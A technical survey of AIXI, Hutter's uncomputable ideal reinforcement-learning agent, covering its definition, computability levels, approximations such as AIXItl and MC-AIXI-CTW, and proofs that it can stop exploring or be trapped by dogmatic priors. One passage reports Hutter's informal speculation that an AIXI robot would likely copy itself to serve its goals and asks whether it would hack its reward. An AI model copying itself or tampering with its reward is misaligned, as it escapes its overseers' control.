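# The limits of AIXI and formally specified alternatives to it

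## What is AIXI?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed its theory in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The agent starts knowing nothing about its world. It treats every computer program as a possible description of that world, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and drops the programs that its experience contradicts. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward under the programs that remain. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the weighted mixture of programs.

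No computer can run AIXI exactly, and in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm. Researchers use it as a reference point. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues treat it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. Because the definition fits on one line, researchers can also prove that it has flaws. Much of the research since 2000 has gone into finding where the definition fails and specifying agents that avoid those failures.

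### Actions, percepts and value

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. In each cycle $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment sends back a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations are camera and sensor readings, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far.

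A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept after any history and action. Both may depend on everything that has happened. Most textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains all the agent needs to know, that the world has finitely many states, and often that the agent can recover from any mistake. Hutter's setting makes none of these assumptions, so a mistake such as driving a robot off a cliff may be permanent.

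To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole future of rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each cycle $k$ has a discount weight $\gamma_k$ that fixes how much a reward in that cycle counts. The weights have a finite sum, so an endless future still has a finite total. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$ is the expected discounted reward from the present cycle $t$ onwards:

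$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the sum of the remaining weights, keeps the value between 0 and 1. An agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles is the special case in which all weights after $m$ are zero.

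If the designer knew the true environment, usually written $\mu$, finding the best policy would be purely a planning problem, which Richard Bellman's equations from the 1950s solve in principle. AIXI is for when nobody knows $\mu$.

### A mixture of all programs

The treatment of the unknown environment goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 studied a simpler problem with no actions in it: given the start of a sequence, predict how it continues. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, a bare model of a computer that can imitate any other, and give it fair coin flips as its program. Solomonoff's universal distribution is the probability that the output begins with a given string $x$:

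$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance that $|p|$ coin flips spell out that program. The sum counts a program only up to the bit at which it has printed $x$. A program of 10 bits contributes about a thousandth and a program of 20 bits about a millionth. Short explanations therefore get most of the weight, but every explanation that fits the data gets some.

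$M$ is a semimeasure rather than a true probability distribution, which means that the continuations of a string may have less total probability than the string itself. Some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing another symbol, so they count towards $x$ but not towards any continuation of it. If $M(x)$ were 0.10, for example, the continuations $x0$ and $x1$ might receive 0.06 and 0.03. The missing 0.01 is called the semimeasure loss.

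Nobody can compute $M$ exactly, because no general method can tell whether a silent program will ever print again. But a computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever the output of a program $p$ reaches $x$. The total only rises and tends to $M(x)$, but there is no way to tell how far it still has to go. A function with such a rising approximation is called lower semicomputable. Computability is a stronger property, which requires a program that can give the value to any desired accuracy. Limit-computability is weaker than both, and requires only a program whose guesses eventually settle on the right value. The guesses may move up and down, and there is no way to tell how close they are. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), limit-computable functions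 are the hardest ones that an ordinary computer can approximate.

The universal distribution can also be built as a weighted sum of hypotheses, and most of the later theory uses this form. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure corresponds to some machine that reads coin flips, so a program can list them all. The universal distribution is then the sum of $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ over every semimeasure $\nu$ on the list, where the weights $w_\nu$ are positive and add up to at most 1. The usual weight is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that identifies $\nu$. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives both constructions, which agree up to a constant factor. The weighted sum makes it clear that the hypotheses include random processes, such as a biased coin, as well as deterministic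 ones.

No term in a mixture's sum is negative, so the total is at least $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ for every component $\nu$ and every string $x$. The mixture therefore dominates each component, meaning that it always assigns at least a fixed positive fraction of the component's probability. Dominance limits the number of wrong predictions. Suppose a program of 100 bits generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Whenever the universal distribution $M$ gives the wrong symbol the higher probability, it gives the right symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the sequence so far drops by at least half. By dominance, that probability can never drop below $2^{-100}$, so $M$ makes at most 100 wrong predictions on the entire sequence.

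To go from sequences to environments, Hutter gave the machine a separate input for the agent's actions. The machine may read actions only up to cycle $t$ before it prints percept $e_t$, so later actions cannot affect earlier percepts. The result is the universal environment mixture:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})$$

The subscript $1{:}t$ means "from cycle 1 to cycle $t$", and the sum runs over all lower semicomputable environments. The double bar separates the percepts, which the mixture predicts, from the actions, which it takes as given. An action is therefore never evidence about which environment the agent is in, and only the percept that follows can change the weights.

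### The choice rule

AIXI puts $\xi$ where a planner would put the true environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this substitution as the step that unifies sequence prediction with decision theory. For a lifetime of $m$ cycles, Hutter writes the action in cycle $k$ as

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

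The line is easiest to read from the right. Here $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ is its length. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when they receive the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The first $k-1$ actions and percepts are the real history, so a program whose output differs from that history contributes nothing to the sum. AIXI learns entirely by eliminating programs in this way. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out that the sum is Solomonoff's distribution with actions added.

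The bracket holds the total reward from now until the end. Maxima and sums alternate in front of it. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each maximum picks the best action for that cycle. These operators are in chronological order because the agent will see percept $k$ before it chooses action $k+1$, so its plan is a tree with a branch for every possible percept. Chess programs search a similar tree, but they assume the opponent's best reply, whereas AIXI averages over the environment's possible replies. The $\arg\max$ returns the best first action instead of its value. With two actions, two percepts and 20 cycles to go, the tree has about a trillion branches, each requiring a sum over infinitely many programs.

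This compact form weights the whole sum of rewards by the probability of a percept sequence that lasts until cycle $m$. A program that outputs rewards for a while but stops producing percepts before $m$ therefore contributes nothing, although the agent would have collected those rewards. Leike proved that the version in Hutter's 2005 book, which has this form, does not correctly maximise expected reward. The corrected rule weights each reward by the probability of the history up to that reward. The two versions agree wherever there is no semimeasure loss, and Leike regards the change as minor. Recent work such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment $\xi$, a definition that also covers infinite lifetimes with discounting. The choice of universal machine $U$ and the rule for breaking ties between equally good actions are still left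 open.

### A worked example

In this example, an agent has two levers, left and right, and a lifetime of three cycles. Its percepts are only rewards. The example assumes that only three programs exist, but the real mixture contains infinitely many, and real programs would be far longer.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
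| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.4 | 1 |

The weights add up to 7/16 rather than 1, but this affects every action equally, so it changes no decision. In cycle 1 the rule picks left, which has an expected total reward of 2.29 over the three cycles, compared with 1.80 for right.

Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.4. Program A predicted 1, so AIXI discards it. Programs B and C predicted 0.4, so they keep their weights of 1/8 and 1/16. These become 2/3 and 1/3 when rescaled to add up to 1.

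Two cycles remain. If the agent pulls left again, it receives 0.4 for certain and learns nothing, because B and C agree about that lever. In the last cycle its best option is left once more, for a total of 0.8. If it pulls right instead, then with probability 2/3 it receives 0, knows that B is true, and returns to the left lever for 0.4. With probability 1/3 it receives 1, knows that C is true, and pulls right again for another 1. The expected total is

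$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times(0+0.4)+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(1+1)\approx 0.93$$

So AIXI pulls right. With only one cycle left, it would have pulled left, since a certain reward of 0.4 is better than a one-in-three chance of 1. It accepts the worse immediate bet because the outcome will show which lever to use in cycle 3. The rule contains no separate bonus for curiosity. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores only where the information is likely to raise later reward.

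### What the agent is certain to learn

The basic guarantee holds when the true environment $\mu$ is among the hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows, the forecasts of $\xi$ about what will happen under $\pi$ approach those of $\mu$ with probability 1 as the history grows.

The proof in Leike's thesis is short. The mixture dominates $\mu$, with the prior weight of $\mu$ as the constant. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that a forecaster that dominates the truth in this way ends up agreeing with it about every future event: the largest gap between their probabilities, over all events, shrinks to zero. Value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the two estimates of value can differ by no more than that gap. Hence

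$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)\to 0$$

and the agent comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly. This may take a long time. On a computable sequence the universal distribution makes few outright errors, yet the probability it gives to the right next symbol climbs towards 1 more slowly than any computable function.

The condition that $\mu$ is among the hypotheses holds for AIXI if the environment is computable. Leike considers this a mild requirement because known physics seems to be computable and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

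The guarantee covers only the history that the agent's own actions produce. The lever example shows why this is not enough for good action. Suppose the agent's lifetime is endless and each reward counts for only a fifth as much as one a cycle earlier. After the first 0.4, the value of staying with the left lever is 0.4. The value of trying the right lever is about 0.39, because the agent discounts later rewards so heavily that it gains little from what it would learn. It therefore pulls left forever. Its forecasts about that lever are all correct, and programs B and C keep their weights of 2/3 and 1/3 because no percept ever distinguishes them. If C is the true program, the theorem still holds, but the agent earns 0.4 per cycle forever when the right lever would pay 1. The agent gets no evidence about actions it does not take, so it can continue to underestimate their value.

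### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning it maximises expected value under its own prior, updated on the history. Genewein and colleagues note that no other agent has a higher average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, although other agents can collect more reward in some environments.

We can check this on the three levers programs by multiplying a policy's total reward in each environment by that environment's prior weight and adding the results. Always pulling left scores 0.975, always pulling right scores about 0.19, and AIXI scores 1. In environment B, however, AIXI earns only 0.8 over its lifetime because it spends a cycle on the right lever, while always pulling left earns 1.2.

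The same calculation over all environments gives the Legg-Hutter measure, which Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in 2007 as a formal definition of intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of the policy before any history. Under this definition, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it does well across many environments, with simple ones counting for more. A weighted average of values equals the value in the weighted mixture, so $\Upsilon(\pi)$ equals $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$. AIXI is by definition the policy that maximizes this value, so no agent has a higher Legg-Hutter score.

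The result is correct, but "most intelligent agent" overstates the achievement, because AIXI and the measure of intelligence share one prior, and changing its weights changes both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some choices of universal prior keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal action. The measure also scores a learner over its whole life. Genewein and colleagues add that the fair comparison for AIXI is therefore a language model's architecture together with its training algorithm. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same training data.

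### Complaints and theorems

Critics raised objections to AIXI long before anyone proved them. Hutter himself imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and asked how it would behave in society. He answered "likely no" to whether it would hack its own reward system, and thought it would likely copy itself if it expected the copies to serve its goals. These informal judgements may be right, but they depend on how the robot fits into the physical world, which the equation does not specify. A formalised limitation is a theorem proving that an exact version of the agent fails to meet a specified standard of success for a specified class of environments.

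The difference matters in practice, because informal judgements about AIXI have turned out wrong. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not limit-computable in general, although a version that comes within any chosen margin of the best value is. Wyeth and Hutter observe that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that AIXI fails if one prior covers both its actions and its percepts. Their own analysis produced one theorem against that agent and one in its favour.

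Most of the theorems since then concern four assumptions in the definition. First, AIXI has unlimited computation, which it needs because its rule sums over all programs, including those that never finish. Second, the agent is separate from its world, which can send it percepts but can never damage or rewrite the rule that selects its actions. Third, the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This excludes any world that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. Fourth, the goal is reward, a number that arrives with each percept. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, extends the definition to other utility functions.

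## How close can a computable agent come to AIXI?

Some uncomputable functions are much easier to approximate than others. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) argue that an ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable. Near-optimal versions of AIXI meet this standard, but AIXI itself may not. However, limit-computability puts no bound on running time, and agents that have to act by a deadline lose much more of AIXI's optimality.

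### Levels of uncomputability

Logicians classify uncomputable problems with the arithmetical hierarchy, which counts the alternating quantifiers ("there is", "for all") needed to state a problem in terms of facts that a computer can check. "Program $n$ halts" means that there is a step at which $n$ stops. This takes one quantifier and begins with "there is", so the problem is in $\Sigma_1$. "Program $n$ halts on every input" means that for all inputs there is such a step. This takes two quantifiers and begins with "for all", so the problem is in $\Pi_2$. A problem is in $\Delta_k$ if it can be stated with $k$ alternating quantifiers both in a form that begins with "there is" and in one that begins with "for all".

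A computer can decide the problems in $\Delta_1$, and the limit-computable problems are those in $\Delta_2$. Problems in $\Delta_3$ are limit-computable only for a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. Problems in $\Delta_4$ are limit-computable only with a stronger oracle, which determines whether programs that use a halting oracle halt.

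The arithmetical hierarchy classifies a probability or value $f(x)$ by how hard it is to determine whether $f(x)$ is greater than a given fraction $q$. The universal environment mixture $\xi$ is in $\Sigma_1$ because a program can approximate it from below with estimates that never decrease. If the true value is above $q$, an estimate eventually exceeds $q$ and the program halts. Otherwise, the program runs forever.

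### Why the agent is harder than its prior

AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program $\mu$ could simulate AIXI, give reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and give reward 1 in every cycle after the agent first does something else. This $\mu$ is computable, so it has some weight $w$ in the mixture. AIXI would receive 0 forever in $\mu$, and as it learned this, its estimate of the value of following its own policy would fall towards 0. Its estimate of the value of deviating would never fall below $w$, because $\mu$ fits every percept so far and gives full reward after a deviation. AIXI would therefore eventually have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

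How far AIXI is from being computable depends on two further steps between the prior and the action. The first is conditioning on the history. The probability that 1 follows $x$ is the probability of $x1$ divided by the probability of $x$, and the approximations to both rise at different rates. Suppose a computer has so far found 0.03 for $x1$ and 0.04 for $x$, which gives a ratio of 0.75. If it then finds more programs that print $x$, and the total for $x$ reaches 0.10 while the total for $x1$ stays at 0.03, the ratio drops to 0.30. The estimates eventually converge, but they can rise or fall along the way, so conditional probabilities are limit-computable and no better. The values of actions are quotients of the same kind, so they are limit-computable too.

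The other step is choosing the best action. If two actions have different values, the estimates of those values eventually settle into the correct order. If the values are equal, the order may keep switching forever, so a program that always picks the action with the higher current estimate may never settle on one. Detecting a tie is harder than breaking it, which puts exact AIXI one level higher, in $\Delta_3$.

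An agent can avoid the problem by accepting a small loss. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is always less than ε below the best possible. To find such a policy, the program can keep its current choice until another action leads by a clear margin. Since the estimates converge, it changes its choice only finitely often, and when two actions are nearly tied, either is good enough. Leike and Hutter also let ε shrink to zero at any computable rate, and the policy is still limit-computable.

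| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a margin ε |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent for a known computable environment | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ (computable) |
| AIXI, corrected definition | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ (limit-computable) |
| AIXI, 2005 definition, endless lifetime | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |

The entries are upper bounds. The 2005 definition has a worse bound because it counts only rewards from histories that continue forever, so looking further ahead can remove rewards as well as add them. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this disadvantage disappears when the lifetime is finite.

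Limit-computability is still a weak guarantee. For one specially built universal machine, an agent within 1/9 of the optimum would have to solve the halting problem. That machine gives much of its prior weight to an environment with two options. One gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain program halts, and otherwise the environment stops producing percepts. The agent's choice then reveals whether the program halts. A limit-computable agent eventually reaches the right choice, but no observer can tell whether it has done so yet, so an agent that has to act by a deadline may act on the wrong choice.

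### What the bounds leave open

Leike and Hutter state without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable. Their theorems support this for the 2005 definition with an endless lifetime and a suitably chosen universal machine. For the corrected definition, they prove only that the optimal policy is not limit-computable in a certain semicomputable environment, which is different from the universal mixture. The proof also depends on a fixed tie-breaking rule, because one of its two actions guarantees a reward of 1, and an agent that always took that action would be optimal and trivial to compute. So the corrected AIXI is incomputable and no higher than $\Delta_3$, but these results do not determine its exact level. The lower bound for near-optimal agents also holds only for particular universal machines.

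The definition of the hierarchy needed some correction. Leike and Hutter's class $\Pi_1$ of real-valued functions leaves out some functions that a computer can approximate from above, because it requires confirming that a number is at most $q$. A falling approximation can confirm that a number is below $q$, but it can never confirm "at most $q$" if the number equals $q$. Leike and Hutter note that their results also hold under a slightly different definition. In June 2026 Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, announced a fuller treatment written with Hutter. *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions* also covers functions that take real numbers as inputs, and researchers can use it to work out the level of a quantity, such as a value, built from the universal distribution by sums and products. For real inputs the theory also assumes extensionality (roughly, that the result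 depends only on the number and not on how it is represented), but Wyeth is unsure whether this assumption is necessary.

### AIXItl: the best program within a time limit

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI. The designer sets a maximum program length $l$ and a maximum computation time $t$ per cycle. The idea is to run every agent program within these limits and follow the best one.

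The difficulty is knowing which program is best. In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. If AIXItl just followed the highest estimate, a program that always printed the largest possible number would always be chosen. AIXItl therefore first searches all proofs up to a fixed length in a formal logical system, and keeps a program only if one of these proofs shows that its estimate never exceeds its true value under $\xi$. In each cycle after that, AIXItl runs all the remaining programs, stops each one after $t$ steps, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

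The resulting agent is at least as good, by its provable estimates, as any program within the limits that has such a proof. It excludes good programs that lack a short enough proof. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason to expect this exclusion to matter less as the limits grow. When rewards are non-negative and can be zero, the value function before conditioning on a history is lower semicomputable, so a program can approach it from below without overshooting. Researchers can use this property to show that AIXItl converges to AIXI, depending on the strength of the proof system.

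There are about $2^l$ programs of length $l$, so a cycle takes time of order $t\cdot 2^l$. For $l=100$, about a dozen characters of text, and a microsecond per program, one action would take about 40 quadrillion years. The initial proof search also takes time exponential in the length of the proofs. Hutter's theorem treats $2^l$ as a constant factor, which is fair in a theorem about growth with $t$, but a factor this large makes the algorithm unusable.

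### MC-AIXI-CTW: an agent that runs

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built what they call the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They replaced its two computationally demanding parts. Context-tree weighting (CTW), a data compression method, replaced the mixture over all programs, and a Monte Carlo tree search replaced the full tree of plans.

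Context-tree weighting turns percepts into bits and predicts each bit from the bits just before it. A model in this scheme is a tree that specifies which recent bits matter. The simplest tree ignores the past and has a single estimate of how often a 1 occurs. A larger tree has separate estimates for different recent pasts, up to a maximum depth $D$. There are 26 such trees of depth at most 3, and 458,330 of depth at most 5. The method averages over all of them without listing any. Each node $n$ stands for a context, and its weighted probability is

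$$P^n_w=\tfrac12\,P_{\mathrm{KT}}(h_n)+\tfrac12\,P^{n0}_w\,P^{n1}_w$$

Here $h_n$ is the sequence of bits that followed context $n$, and $P_{\mathrm{KT}}$ is the probability of that sequence under a simple counting rule. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the rule assigns probability $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$ to the next bit being 1. The first term covers the case where the context is already long enough, and the second splits the context by one earlier bit. At the maximum depth only the first term remains. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) shows that the value at the root equals a mixture over every tree, with more weight on smaller trees.

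Suppose the maximum depth is 1 and the sequence is 01010101, preceded by a 1. The tree that uses no earlier bits gives these eight bits a probability of about 0.001. The tree that uses the previous bit gives them about 0.075, because a 0 follows every 1 and a 1 follows every 0. The two trees start with equal weight, so after eight bits the second has about 99 percent of the total weight. The agent's version includes actions in the contexts but never predicts them, in keeping with Hutter's double bar. After $t$ cycles, its memory use is at most proportional to $tD$ for a given set of percepts, whereas a complete tree would have on the order of $2^D$ nodes.

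A full search over $m$ cycles takes time proportional to the number of action–percept pairs raised to the power $m$. Veness and colleagues instead plan with ρUCT, an algorithm that simulates many possible futures and stores the results in a growing tree. At each simulated decision, it favors actions with a high average reward so far, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The context-tree model supplies a random percept after each action, and the algorithm uses the total reward from each simulation to update the averages at the nodes it visited. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the true values under the model. The algorithm also updates the model along each simulated future, so a plan's estimated value includes the benefit of information that would lead to better choices later, as in the example with the two levers.

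Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a three-card form of poker, and a Pac-Man game in which the agent sees only part of the maze. It started each game or maze without knowing the rules. It came close to the best possible average reward on the smaller problems but remained well short of it on Pac-Man, by far the largest.

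A theorem in the same work explains what a restricted class of models costs. The total expected squared error of a Bayesian mixture's predictions is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\big\{-\ln w_\rho+D(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\big\}$$

where $\rho$ ranges over the models, $w_\rho$ is the prior weight and $D(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$ measures how badly $\rho$ predicts data from the true environment $\mu$. For AIXI in a computable environment, one of the models is $\mu$ itself. The second term is then zero, and the total error is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ however long the agent lives. A context tree has no such protection. If a door opens only for an agent that remembers a sign it saw more than $D$ bits ago, every tree in the class is wrong, and the bound can grow for as long as the agent runs.

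Later work has mostly tried to widen the class. In 2022 Ng and two colleagues replaced the last $D$ bits with features defined by logical formulas about the history, and used the resulting agent to control simulated epidemics on large contact networks. A designer still has to supply a suitable language of features. *A Model-Free Universal AI* takes a different theoretical approach, with an agent that predicts future returns instead of percepts.

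### A mixture without missing probability

A mixture of only the computable probability measures would avoid the semimeasure loss of the mixture in AIXI's definition, but no program can identify exactly the programs that compute such measures. Leike and Hutter studied a related change that removes the contribution of every program whose output ends. For some universal machines, the result is not even limit-computable. Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured that a mixture of the computable measures was not limit-computable either.

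In August 2026, Wyeth proved in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* that a mixture of the computable measures can be limit-computable. The algorithm, which Wyeth had developed with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter, converts every program into a computable measure. If a program already computes a measure, the algorithm leaves that measure unchanged.

The conversion treats a program's outputs as ever narrower intervals for the probability of each string. At stage $t$, it runs the program for up to $t$ steps, collects the intervals produced so far, and checks that they have the right widths, that they shrink, and that the probabilities of a string's continuations can add up to that of the string. If a check fails, it accepts nothing further from that program. At every stage, it then outputs a genuine measure that fits the collected intervals, using a fixed rule that puts as much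 probability as possible on the alphabetically earliest strings. If there are no intervals, the rule puts all the probability on an endless run of zeros.

If the program computes a measure, the intervals converge to it. If the program fails or gets stuck, it supplies only finitely many intervals, and the rule turns these into a single computable measure. The result is a valid measure in both cases, although nobody can tell at any given stage which case applies. The final step adds up the converted measures with positive weights that sum to exactly 1.

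The new mixture dominates every computable measure, so it predicts computable sequences well. An AIXI built on it would have no semimeasure loss to interpret, but would be no faster. Although the mixture is not lower semicomputable, Wyeth doubts that this is a significant sacrifice, since an agent needs conditional probabilities, and those of the universal distribution are also only limit-computable. The mixture does lose something by not dominating the universal distribution, which predicts some infinite sequences better. Wyeth takes the result as a reason to doubt that Solomonoff's choice of prior is uniquely natural.

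### Choosing what to compute

A theory of bounded rationality would describe how an agent should act when thinking takes time and energy. Such an agent has to decide which calculations are worth doing, when to stop, and whether to use a calculator. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) argues that AIXI cannot directly provide this theory, because it has unlimited computation and never faces these decisions. Wyeth had tried to design an AIXI that would send a few bits of advice to a bounded reasoner, and concluded that AIXI's computing power left little of interest to study.

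AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW both limit computation, but neither agent's theory specifies how to allocate it well. AIXItl gives every surviving program the same time limit in every cycle, whether the decision is trivial or hard. In MC-AIXI-CTW, the designers choose the tree depth and search budget.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a thought experiment in which such a choice would matter. An agent may take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent's hardware. Soares argues that AIXI cannot represent the possibility that thinking will heat it up. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controlled what its hardware computed would learn the effects of each computation, just as it learns the effects of other actions. That seems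 right, but the designer of the approximation must still decide which computations count as actions and which run without being chosen.

Wyeth still expects that studying approximations could lead to progress on bounded reasoning. Other researchers approach it through uncertainty about the results of unfinished calculations, as in logical induction. Wyeth's own work sets the problem aside and asks how an agent with unlimited computation should act when it is part of the world. Wyeth acknowledges that this separation is risky, because any agent inside a computationally bounded universe is bounded too. The unlimited agent can therefore only be a limit of real agents, and that limit may depend on whether computing power grows faster in the agent or in the world around it.

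## Does AIXI learn to act well?

AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its actions. Hutter hoped it would also act optimally, and wrote in his 2005 book, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), he also conjectured that AIXI's average performance would approach the best possible in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. By 2015, Leike and Hutter had shown that AIXI's other optimality guarantees either depend on its prior or hold for every agent. Some later agents do learn to act optimally in the long run, but they have to try everything, including actions that may destroy them.

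### Why AIXI stops exploring

In the earlier lever example, AIXI stayed with the worse lever because of heavy discounting and hand-picked weights. Orseau proved, without relying on either, that for any fixed prior over all computable environments, there is a computable environment in which AIXI falls short of optimal behavior forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short version of the proof.

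In one deterministic environment $\mu$, the agent has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2 per step. The exploratory action starts a detour that gives no reward and lasts so long that, if the agent starts it at step $t$, the value of all its future rewards is at most $1/t$. If AIXI took the detour infinitely many times, the true value of its policy at the start of each detour would tend to zero. AIXI's estimate of that value would also have to tend to zero, because AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows.

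But the estimate cannot fall that far. Because $\mu$ fits every percept so far, its weight never drops below its prior weight $w$, and in $\mu$ the agent could earn 1/2 per step by staying put. AIXI's estimate of the best available value is therefore at least $w/2$. If $w$ is 1/1000, the estimate is at least 0.0005, but a detour that starts after step 2,000 is worth less than that. This is a contradiction, so AIXI must eventually stop taking detours.

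A second environment could match $\mu$ until after that last detour and then give a reward of 1 per step for the exploratory action. AIXI would have the same experiences in both environments, so it would stay with the safe action and receive 1/2 per step forever when it could receive 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) still describes AIXI's behaviour as the most rational. That is a reasonable view, since each detour gives up some reward and AIXI has seen no sign that the next one will bring more. But rational behaviour in this sense does not guarantee that the agent will learn to act well.

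### The dogmatic prior

AIXI does badly in Orseau's environment because the environment changes in a way AIXI cannot detect. A bad prior can do more damage, because it can prevent exploration from the start.

Suppose an agent has a habit that pays 0.5 per step, and there is one action it has never tried. It gives weight 0.4 to the hypothesis that this action would pay 1 per step from then on. It gives weight 0.6 to the hypothesis that any departure from the habit brings a reward of 0 forever. The expected value of trying the action is

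$$0.6\times 0+0.4\times 1=0.4$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent keeps its habit. As in the lever example, its later percepts never distinguish the two hypotheses, so their weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. If the untried action gives a reward of 1, the agent misses half the available reward forever.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a prior of this kind for any habit that a computer can carry out. They call it the dogmatic prior. Let $\pi$ be the habit and $\xi$ an ordinary universal environment mixture. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The new mixture is

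$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is any small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because it contains $\xi$ and so gives some weight to every computable environment. As long as the agent follows the habit, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so their relative weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. A departure is worth nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, which makes it worth less than $\varepsilon$ overall. The agent therefore follows the habit whenever it expects the habit to be worth more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the punishing environment has about 91 percent of the weight, and only an expected value of 0.1 or less could make the agent give up its habit.

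This can make AIXI fail at very simple tasks. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the habit is a rule that gets every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI follows the rule and earns an average of 1/3 per step, while an agent that guesses at random earns 1/2. The threat works only on an agent that values future rewards, so an AIXI that considers only the next reward succeeds at sequence prediction.

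The same work contains another bad prior, for agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. With two actions, each program for the universal machine begins with a key of $m$ bits, one for each step, and a 1 swaps the two actions at its step. All keys are equally likely, so on average the agent's actions have no effect on its percepts. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

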